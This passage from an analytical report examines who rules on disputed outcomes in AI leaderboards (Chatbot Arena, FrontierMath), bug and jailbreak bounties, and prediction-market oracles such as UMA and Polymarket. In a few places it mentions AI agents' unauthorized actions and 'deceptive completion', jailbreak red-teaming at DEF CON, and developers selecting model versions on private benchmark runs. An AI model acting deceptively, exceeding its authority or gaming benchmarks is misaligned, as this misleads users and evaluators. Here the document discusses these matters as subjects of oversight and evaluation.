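Arena can also reorder its ranking without collecting new votes. Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists, even when the content is no better. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction for this called style control.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the method, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry calculation as if it were another competitor. For each battle, it records how the two answers differ in length and formatting. It divides the difference in length, for instance, by the two lengths combined, so that 20 extra words matter a lot between short answers and very little between long ones. The calculation then estimates how much of each win is due to style and bases a model's rating on the rest.

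After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and on difficult questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Style control began as an optional view and is now the default on the main text leaderboard. It has a good rationale, but votes can't settle whether it is correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for example when a model shows its reasoning, and in that case the correction removes points the model earned. In August 2025, Arena itself dropped the correction from its leaderboard of models that search the web and returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, because style seemed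 to work differently there.

The researchers published the method before they had a company or any paying customers, so it is hard to explain as a favor to a customer. Arena would find it harder to show that a similar change today wasn't one. In September 2026 it revised its score for how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks step by step) respond to correction. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The new score is more sensible, but it also helps the newest models from the leading developers, which need correcting less often. Arena addressed its explanation of the change to "the community and our customers".

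### Following the money

Arena's founders announced the company on 17 April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). They had not yet settled on a business model. Their announcement promised that the leaderboard "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider". The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* began less than two weeks later.

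| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million in seed funding |
| September 2025 | Launch of AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses |
| January 2026 | $150 million in funding at a $1.7 billion valuation, with annualized revenue of $30 million |
| June 2026 | Annualized revenue reaches $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million in funding at a $3.1 billion valuation |

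The paid service gives customers a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. Constantin reported that customers pay by use rather than by subscription. Sacra, an investment research firm, says Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations, battles and votes a customer runs, and therefore with how actively developers test and release models. If any of the paid work involves testing unreleased variants, a strict cap on variants would reduce Arena's revenue.

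Arena is also connected to the ranked companies through its investors. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Khosla invested early in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

Arena's defense is that developers cannot pay to have a model listed or removed. Its co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos said this in an interview summarized by Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision*, where he also called the public leaderboard a "charity" and a loss leader. There is no evidence that Arena has broken this rule. It also has a strong commercial reason to keep it, since developers pay for Arena's evaluations largely because the public takes its rankings seriously. In terms of the honesty condition, a proven sale of rankings would make the loss L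 enormous, and the published votes and code give outsiders some chance of discovering crude manipulation.

However, the defense covers less than it seems to. A customer that buys better information about what Arena's voters like can use it to build a model that those voters will rank higher, without anyone tampering with a vote. Customers could also influence the many decisions that votes don't settle, such as which formula to use, which votes to exclude and when to retire a model. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July. Arena may well have had a good reason, but it gave none in the changelog, so readers have to trust that it did.

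Arena now asks for this trust on safety as well. On 8 October 2026 it launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how reliably they behave as agents for real users. The failures it covers include unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". The operator's judgment matters much more in a safety index than in a vote between two answers, because the operator defines what counts as a failure, while voters decide for themselves which answer they prefer.

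Four days after launching the index, Arena changed how it calculates another of its agent scores. An AI judge replaced the rules for deciding when an agent had misused a computer's command line. The old rules had counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. Many models changed position as a result of the switch. If Arena revised its definition of an unauthorized action in the same way, a developer could go from looking risky to looking safe without changing its model.

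### FrontierMath

Arena's customers pay for analysis of the public's votes, whereas OpenAI paid for the questions in the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark consists of hundreds of original, mostly unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

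On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch disclosed only around then, in a note added to its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's support. After a public complaint in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

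Epoch then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of about 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but the gap had innocent explanations. OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different setup, the two tests covered different versions of the problem set, and the released model was not the one from December.

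A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't stop a developer from using test results to choose among versions of a model. If the developer can run the test privately as often as it likes, it would gain from this selection in the same way as a developer with many private variants on Arena.

The holdout set lets Epoch check for both problems. If a model does much better on the 250 or so problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the 50 whose solutions it doesn't have, something is probably wrong. But 50 problems make a weak test. If a model's true solve rate is 25% on both sets, chance alone will often produce a gap of 7 percentage points, and only a gap of more than about 13 would be clear evidence. A developer could therefore gain several points unfairly, and the gap would still look like chance.

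In 2025, Epoch added a harder tier of 50 problems, also with OpenAI's funding, and withheld a larger share of them. OpenAI received 30, and Epoch kept the questions and solutions for the other 20. This makes it harder for OpenAI to prepare for the withheld problems, but with so few of them, comparing scores on the two sets is even less precise. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the gap between the two scores would have to reach about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

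## Who decides whether a bounty or prize is owed?

A company that runs a bounty decides for itself which claims to accept, and it owes money whenever it accepts one. A leaderboard operator, by contrast, doesn't owe anyone money if it ranks a model one place too low.

### From report to payment

Microsoft publishes detailed bounty terms, which make a good example of how a claim proceeds. The table follows its *Bounty Program Guidelines* from scope to public disclosure.

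| Step | What Microsoft decides | What the finder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the bounty covers, and whether to change or cancel it at any time | Choose whether to take part |
| Submission | How to use the report, under a permanent, royalty-free license | Very little, since the license is irrevocable even if Microsoft pays nothing |
| Triage (first review) | Whether the flaw is real and eligible, typically within two weeks | Ask once for a re-review, within 30 days |
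| Duplicate check | Whether somebody reported the flaw earlier | Ask for the re-review, or hope for a partial award for new information |
| Severity rating | How serious the flaw is and how complete the report is | Ask for the re-review |
| Payment | How much to pay, in a decision that is "final and binding" | Ask for the re-review, then claim damages of up to $100 |
| Disclosure | When the flaw counts as fixed | Publish an outline after the fix, and the details of the attack 30 days later |

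The finder's bargaining position is strongest just before submission, because afterwards Microsoft can repair the flaw whether or not it pays. A finder who sets a deadline for the repair forfeits the reward, and Microsoft may ban a finder who threatens to publish unless it pays more. The ban on threats is reasonable because allowing them would allow extortion, but it means the finder can only try to persuade Microsoft to pay.

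Duplicate rulings are especially hard for a finder to dispute because the earlier reports are confidential. Microsoft's guidelines are also inconsistent about flaws it already knows about, and Microsoft decides which rule applies. The eligibility criteria exclude all such flaws, but under the FAQ, the first outsider to report a known but unfixed flaw is owed a reward.

The severity rating can matter as much as whether the flaw is real. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its AI assistant, a complete report of a code injection flaw earns $30,000 if Microsoft rates it critical, $5,000 if moderate and nothing if low. An incomplete report earns a tenth as much.

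Finders who live in the United States can take a dispute to a neutral arbitrator or a small claims court. But the terms cap damages at $100, so an arbitrator who found that Microsoft had wrongly refused a $30,000 reward might still award only $100. If the award is larger than Microsoft's last settlement offer, Microsoft raises it to $1,000 and also pays legal fees.

Saving money is probably a weak motive for refusing valid claims. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft paid more than $17 million in bounties in one recent year. Refusing a $30,000 claim would save it less than 0.2% of that. A team's wish to clear its backlog or avoid admitting an embarrassing flaw may be a stronger motive. The main restraint on the company is the risk that researchers will stop sending it reports, and that risk is smaller when researchers can't compare their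 rejections.

### What AI companies pay for

The standard bounties at all four companies leave out most complaints about what a model writes. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, and handles them in occasional private programs. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements from its bounty for security flaws, and runs the separate jailbreak program that pays up to $35,000. Microsoft accepts reports about harmful content but doesn't normally pay for them, and Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs such reports to a channel outside the company's AI bounty.

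OpenAI's reason, given on its security bounty page, is that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That is a fair description of the problem, but it means that someone who finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice can usually report it through a form but has no claim to a reward. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks. A grant pays for the work whatever it finds, so nobody has to decide whether a finding earned the money.

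| Company | Who rules | What the finder must keep secret | Review of a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its safety and security bounty teams | Participants in the private biology program sign a nondisclosure agreement | None described in the program announcements |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Security flaws until it gives written confirmation, and jailbreaks indefinitely unless it consents | None described in the program rules |
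| Google | A reward panel | The flaw, until Google has had reasonable notice | The panel may reconsider an amount if it gets new information |
| Microsoft | Its engineers and bounty team | The flaw until the fix, and details of the attack for 30 more days | One re-review by Microsoft |

The Google entries come from the company's general bounty rules, where it describes the program as "experimental and discretionary" and reserves the right to cancel it at any time. SecurityWeek reported that Google set up a single panel to review all rewards for its AI bounty, which offers up to $20,000 before bonuses.

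Some criteria are easier for a finder to check than others. OpenAI requires certain attacks on AI agents to work at least half the time, which a finder can test before submitting. The result can still depend on how many attempts OpenAI makes, which its announcement doesn't specify. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. Anthropic gives participants in its jailbreak program the questions it will use, but they can't work out the reward themselves because it grades the answers with an internal rubric.

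A company can also treat a flaw as known before fixing it. Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about one class of flaws in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates because it is already working on a broad repair. Microsoft's Copilot bounty likewise excludes types of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Neither company would want to pay many people for reporting the same problem, but the finder has to trust the company about what the repair will cover.

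If Anthropic changes the rules of its security bounty, the old rules still apply to flaws that researchers have already reported. Researchers who have spent weeks on a flaw but not yet reported it don't get this protection. Microsoft lists 16 revisions to its Copilot bounty since the launch in October 2023. In September 2025, for example, it removed "model manipulation" from the flaws it pays for, to match its own severity classification.

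### The OLMo exercise

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

A report had to show that OLMo's behavior conflicted with its documentation. The judges asked whether the problem was important, supported by the evidence, and contrary to what the developers had promised. Some judges came from the Allen Institute, which developed OLMo, and others from the UL Research Institutes, its safety partner, so the developer helped judge its own model. The software logged every prompt and answer so that finders could not show only the failures. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data.

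The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often objecting that the finder had shown one example of a known weakness instead of a pattern. They also changed the criteria twice on the first day. They first added a $50 payment for interesting single examples, while keeping the $500 reward for evidence of a systematic flaw. After receiving a large number of jailbreaks, they stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks.

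One security engineer was frustrated and objected when the judges refused his single examples. He then benefited from the $50 rewards, but was frustrated and objected again when his jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several discussions with the judges, he produced broader evidence and won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all payouts. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, but those payments also encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks.

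Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The participants' documentation seemed to allow this use, but other documentation they had not seen ruled it out. The judges added the exclusion to the participants' version. This warned users, but it resolved the conflict by narrowing the documented uses rather than changing the model. Commercial bounties pay little for such a finding. Microsoft excludes flaws that it can address by changing documentation, Anthropic pays $100 at its discretion, and Google usually pays $100 to $500 if the incorrect documentation is likely to make users less secure.

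The judges discovered during the event that OLMo's safety filter was more permissive than they expected. Participants had no information about this setting, so some unknowingly reported a fault in how the organizers had connected the filter to the model. Harmfulness was also hard to judge because it sometimes depended on the user's intentions, or on what different cultures consider taboo.

Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, taking the finders' side in discussions and helping them improve their reports. This probably prevented some wrong rejections, but it would be expensive for a company with thousands of reports. McGregor and colleagues helped run the process and report no independent check of the rejected claims, so the exercise can't show how often the judges were wrong.

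### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, offered $1 million in prizes for software that could detect deepfakes, videos altered with AI. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosted the contest. By the time it closed in March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted more than 35,000 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Facebook then tested the models on 10,000 videos that no participant had seen.

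A team called All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings. Facebook disqualified the winning entries of the top two teams for using outside data before it announced the winners in June. Selim Seferbekov took first place, and All Faces Are Real came seventh, outside the five winning places.

The rules allowed outside data if everyone could use it for free and the team posted it on the contest forum before the deadline. All Faces Are Real had taken faces from YouTube videos under a license that permits commercial use, and from a public collection of Flickr photographs. According to the team's account in Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), Facebook and Kaggle said the team had met the rule on outside data but had broken the rule on documentation that winners must supply. The organizers asked for permission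 from each person pictured, but the team had no way of identifying them.

Facebook held that the outside data broke the contest rules. The team also quoted Facebook as saying that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". The concern was serious because a person who uploads a video can license the footage without the consent of everyone in it. Facebook had built its own training set with about 3,500 paid actors who had agreed to take part.

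However, Facebook and Kaggle had months to make the requirement clear. Seferbekov had asked on the forum how they would check outside data, and his question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. There is no sign that Facebook wanted a particular team to win. Facebook believed it was enforcing an existing rule, but the team saw the decision as a rule change made after the results were in. The contest rules limited any damages to a participant's out-of-pocket expenses, up to $10.

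The money was available in this case, unlike in the FTX Future Fund's prize, which went unpaid when its funder collapsed.

### Why companies want the final say

Anyone can claim a bounty, and checking a claim often takes much longer than making it. AI has widened this gap by making it easy to write a detailed report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Its bounty, which opened in 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. By January 2026, the share of reports that proved correct had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, as the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) recounts. The team had gone from reading fewer than seven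 reports for every real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

The project ended the bounty on 31 January. It had concluded that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Any researcher still partway through an investigation lost the chance of a reward, but the rule change applied to everyone and the project had an obvious reason for it.

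Ending the rewards solved only part of the problem. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that invented reports stayed rare, but the total number rose again as AI tools got better at finding bugs. Many of the new reports describe real bugs that don't affect security, and several people using the same tools may find the same bug. These better reports take longer to assess. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest.

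Larger companies have also cut back their bounties. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid. Reports from before that date were unaffected (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub split its bounty into public and private programs after a similar influx of reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic made an earlier jailbreak bounty invitation-only to give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

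Secrecy is another reason to keep rulings in-house, because a jailbreak that draws out information about biological weapons may still work on another company's model after Anthropic has fixed its own. But Anthropic also forbids participants to disclose its test questions or details of its safeguards, so a participant who thinks Anthropic graded a report wrongly can't show the evidence to an outside expert without permission.

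curl could open up its rulings because most of its reports are less dangerous. Its maintainers had already been setting the severity of valid reports together with the finder, as Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explained. Since 26 October 2026, the project has handled all reports of low or medium severity in public. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can now comment on a rating, and the team may reconsider if someone makes a convincing case, as Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, promised. AI companies could do the same with minor flaws, though hardly with working jailbreaks for biological weapons.

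### Bringing in outsiders

Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd can review reports on a company's behalf. This puts a third party between the finder and the company that owes the money. But the company pays the platform and usually makes the final decision, and the platform's staff may have interests of their own.

In July 2022, HackerOne disclosed that one of its employees had read confidential reports and resubmitted the flaws directly to HackerOne's customers under a false name to collect rewards. The employee had access to its systems for less than three months before a customer complained about a threatening message that resembled an earlier report. HackerOne identified the employee within a day and cut off access. An employee of the body that handled claims had become a claimant, which is a crude form of capture from within. The customer could spot the resemblance because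 it had seen both reports, while the original finder would have seen only their own.

Other proposals aim to protect people who look for flaws. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Microsoft treats research that follows its rules as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action. But each company decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and Microsoft warns that it can't stop a third party from suing.

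McGregor and colleagues want safe harbor to cover independent testing even where a developer has no formal program. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with standard forms for reporting flaws and a shared center that would pass reports to every affected developer. If the center kept dated copies, it could also settle who reported a flaw first. But it would have to guard a valuable collection of unfixed flaws, and no developer would owe a reward just because the center forwarded a report.

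Binding arbitration can settle whether a reward is owed. Immunefi, a platform for bounties on cryptocurrency software, has tried it with the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation. Projects that opt in agree to let an outside arbitrator settle disputes over rewards. Arbitration suits cryptocurrency fairly well because projects publish what they pay for each level of severity, and an arbitrator can often estimate how much money a flaw put at risk. A researcher who wins may still collect little if the project's developers are anonymous or have spent the money.

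Arbitration also makes sense only for large rewards. Suppose a finder has a 40% chance of winning and would pay $10,000 in costs they can't recover. On average, they would gain $4,000 by pursuing a $35,000 reward but lose $8,000 by pursuing a $5,000 one.

An arbitrator in a dispute over an AI jailbreak would need access to the company's secret questions and grading rubric, and probably advice from a biologist. The company could provide the questions and rubric under a confidentiality agreement. The company would also have to give up its "sole discretion" over rewards, because otherwise the arbitrator might have no standard for overruling it.

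## Who rules on a disputed forecast?

A company that runs a bounty saves money when it rejects a claim, but a prediction market usually doesn't save money by ruling either way, because the losing traders' money pays the winners. For each matching pair of contracts, the exchange pays $1 to the holder of "Yes" if the event happens or to the holder of "No" if it doesn't. Traders have the most to gain from a wrong ruling, and on one of the largest markets some of them help decide the rulings.

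Polymarket, a prediction market whose contracts trade on a blockchain, sends disputes on its international site to a vote of people who hold a digital token issued by UMA, a separate crypto project. On its American site, Polymarket's own staff rule, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent handbook. Staff also rule at Kalshi, a rival exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures markets. On Metaculus, where forecasters compete mainly for points, the platform's staff or a panel they appoint decide how a question resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls experts about AI, lets the experts themselves decide the outcome of at least one of its questions.

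| Platform | Who rules on a dispute | Can the judges have a stake? | What happens when the wording is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's international site | UMA token holders, with one vote per token | Yes, they may hold contracts in the same market | Polymarket may publish a clarification, and the voters decide what to make of it |
| Kalshi | Kalshi's staff | Kalshi collects fees whoever wins, but an affiliated company trades on the exchange | Kalshi may settle at its own discretion, including at a price between $0 and $1 |
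| Metaculus | Staff or an appointed panel | Little money is involved outside prize tournaments | Staff may cancel the question, and nobody's forecast counts |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel | For one question about AI progress, the panel itself | The forecasters are the judges | Each expert uses their own judgment |

### From a proposed answer to a vote

A blockchain can't look up the news, so a market that runs on one needs an oracle, the procedure that tells it which outcome occurred. UMA's oracle accepts any proposed answer that nobody challenges. Polymarket's documentation sets out the steps:

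1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone may challenge the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. A first challenge starts a new round with a fresh proposal.
4. If somebody challenges the second proposal too, a debate follows for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord server, where anyone can submit evidence.
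5. UMA token holders then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve in total.

Each voter must first stake tokens by locking them up as a deposit. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), votes stay secret until the voting ends, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. When UMA introduced this voting system in 2023, it set a small penalty of 0.1% of the stake, so a voter with $1 million staked would lose $1,000 for a wrong vote.

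The bonds deter carelessness better than manipulation. The winner of a dispute gets their own bond back and half of the loser's, so a challenger risks $750 to gain $375. Someone with no position in the market should therefore challenge only if they are at least two-thirds sure of winning. But $750 is little deterrent to a trader with $100,000 staked on the result.

Most proposed answers go unopposed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records and counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Many disputes are routine. In a sample studied in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), more than half arose because somebody had proposed an answer before the market was due to resolve. The vote matters most in the few remaining disputes, where the rules and the facts leave room for argument.

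Polymarket leaves the ruling to others but still writes the rules, and it often clarifies them after trading has begun. It may publish "additional context" as long as this does not change the fundamental intent of the question. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications. Of those that could be matched to a request for an answer, 83% came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Some traders may therefore have bought contracts under one reading of the rules and held them under another. Voters "should" consider the clarifications but are not bound by them.

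### When is a vote worth buying?

UMA pays voters for agreeing with the majority, because the oracle has no other record of the truth to check their votes against. This works well when the answer is obvious, because each voter expects the others to vote for the truth and does the same. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralized prediction markets, compares the harder cases to a beauty contest in which judges win by picking the contestant they think the other judges will pick. If a few large holders make it known that they favor a wrong answer, a voter who knows better may follow them to avoid the penalty for voting against the majority.

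A determined trader could also buy the result. Suppose the trader needs N tokens to control the vote, buys them at an average price of b, and sells them afterwards at a price of s. Let G be the payout on the trader's contracts minus what they cost. Buying the vote is profitable if

G > N × (b − s)

The right-hand side is the net cost of the votes. It excludes the penalty for voting with the minority, because a trader who controls the vote is in the majority and the honest voters pay that penalty.

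Suppose an outcome is plainly false and its contracts have fallen to 5 cents. A trader buys 8 million of them for $400,000. If the vote goes the trader's way, the contracts pay $8 million, a gain of $7.6 million. Controlling the vote takes 10 million tokens at $2 each, or $20 million. If the resulting scandal drives the token down to $1.40, the trader recovers $14 million, losing $6 million on the tokens but making $1.6 million overall. If the token falls to $1, the trader loses $10 million on the tokens and $2.4 million overall. The scheme breaks even when the token's price falls by 38%.

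UMA's security therefore rests largely on the token losing value after a corrupt ruling, which is reasonable to expect if everybody can see that the ruling was false. The oracle is weakest on ambiguous questions, which are also the most likely to reach a vote. A corrupt ruling on one of these may look like a defensible reading of the rules, so the token's price may hardly move, and the votes then cost almost nothing.

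Two other things make an attack cheaper than in the example. The trader can use the same tokens to vote in every open dispute, and so profit from several markets while paying for the votes once. *SoK* also points out that if a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attacker needs less money.

Liu and colleagues would make the attacker's loss certain by letting anyone who thinks a vote came out wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can confiscate the stake of those who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate the traders they hurt. The design requires the stake needed to control a vote to be at least as large as the possible gain. In the example, the trader would risk $20 million to win $7.6 million. The design also pays voters to check evidence. In simulations with Polymarket's past disputes, 99% of the markets that met the stake requirement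 needed no more than about $120 in such rewards, under mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking. But somebody has to choose the reviewer, so the design limits the need to trust an operator without removing it.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders had exchanged about $7 million of contracts. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and the UMA vote upheld it. The two countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

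Jakobson, in *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blamed a "whale", a holder with a very large stake, who had cast about 25% of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling had gone against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but it gave no refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

A holder with a quarter of the votes can't decide a result alone, since an answer needs about 65%. Other voters must have voted the same way, whether because they read the rules differently, held "Yes" contracts themselves, or expected the large holder to win. The public record doesn't show which. All of these explanations are more plausible when votes are concentrated than when they are spread among many small voters. *SoK* reports that by October 2025 the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 held over 65%, enough to decide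 any dispute together.

UMA responded in August 2025 by letting only approved addresses propose an answer, though anyone could still challenge one, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) put the first list at 37 addresses. In November 2026, Polymarket's documentation still read "anyone can propose a resolution."

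The restriction should prevent many of the routine disputes, because inexperienced proposers often answered too early and held up markets for days. It does much less to prevent the problem in the Ukraine market, where the challenge worked but the vote went wrong. It also gave Polymarket more influence over the process. PolymarketGuide's *Why the Changes Were Made* says Polymarket could, for example, allow only its own team to propose the winner of a presidential election.

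### Voters who also bet

UMA doesn't stop people from voting on markets in which they hold contracts. The Wall Street Journal used blockchain records to measure how common this is, and Chepkova (2026) summarized its findings that May in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. More than 1,150 markets had been disputed since January, more than in all of 2025.

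The 60% figure is less worrying than it sounds, since a voter with a Polymarket account may have no position in the disputed market. The one-in-five figure is more informative, though a single conflicted voter with few tokens does not change the outcome. That figure is probably too low, because traders can hide a position by holding it in a wallet that nobody has connected to the one they vote with.

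One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on. UMA.rocks, a group he belonged to, removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest."

This defense has some merit. Reading the rules of an obscure market and checking the evidence can take hours, and UMA's rewards may not justify the effort. The people who have already done this work are mostly those who bet. But they could share what they know without voting, just as the parties to a lawsuit present evidence without sitting on the jury. UMA already has a debate period in which traders can post evidence and arguments. However, a rule against voting on a market in which one holds a position would be hard to enforce among anonymous wallets, and it might leave too few informed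 voters.

### Was the Iran deal permanent?

The largest test came a month later, over a group of Polymarket markets on whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal, each with a different deadline. By 15 June 2026 traders had exchanged more than $345 million of contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). This trading volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so the sum that depended on the ruling was smaller.

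Over the weekend before the 15 June deadline, both governments announced an agreement. The market's rules, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), required a qualifying deal to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to otherwise clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities".

The agreement supported both readings. It declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but it also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The losing traders also objected that nobody had signed it by the deadline. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports their view that the formal signing took place only on 17 June, when Donald Trump appeared to sign alongside the French president. This objection was weaker, because the rules also accepted unequivocal public confirmation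 by both governments. Trump had called the deal complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed it. The traders had a stronger case that the end to military operations was not permanent. Trump said of the agreement on 17 June, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them".

The vote upheld "Yes". Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that the largest voter had 16.7% of the voting power and that the top seven, who all voted "Yes", had 50.3%. He concluded that these seven had decided a question worth a quarter of a billion dollars. An analysis cited by NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) found at least three wallets that had bet "Yes" on Polymarket and voted "Yes" on UMA, in a vote with 565 participants.

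Agniyahu's figures don't show that the seven changed the result. On 17 June, while voting was still open, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes". If the final tally was similar and the seven had abstained, about 98% of the remaining votes would still have been for "Yes". Most voters may have thought the rules were met, or many may have followed the large holders, and the tally can't show which. A split vote would have been easier to interpret, but the penalty for voting with the losing side discourages split votes.

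Losing traders told CTech that Polymarket had ignored repeated complaints and that they intended to take legal action. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation.

Another dispute that June has a closer parallel in AI. Traders were betting on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May. Some argued that it had sold in time but had disclosed the sale only afterwards, in a regulatory filing. UMA's voters ruled "No". A question about whether a model will pass a test by the end of the year can lead to the same kind of dispute if the developer runs the test in December and publishes the result in January.

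### Did the November overhaul change who rules?

UMA token holders still decided disputed outcomes on Polymarket after its overhaul in November 2026. According to Polymarket's documentation at the end of that month, any answer that was challenged twice went to a vote of those holders. The exception is a class of markets on whether a price will go up or down, which resolve automatically from a data feed.

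*UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a July code review by the security firm OpenZeppelin, shows that the software behind the new version does give some insiders more control. UMA's team opens each request for an answer and sets the bond and the length of the challenge window. Certain managers can override those settings for a single market, and can also change who may propose an answer. An outcome becomes final only when an approved party records it, and the code sets no time limit for doing so. The review also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter a result directly if a request gets stuck. This power bypasses the vote, although its existence doesn't mean that Polymarket has used it.

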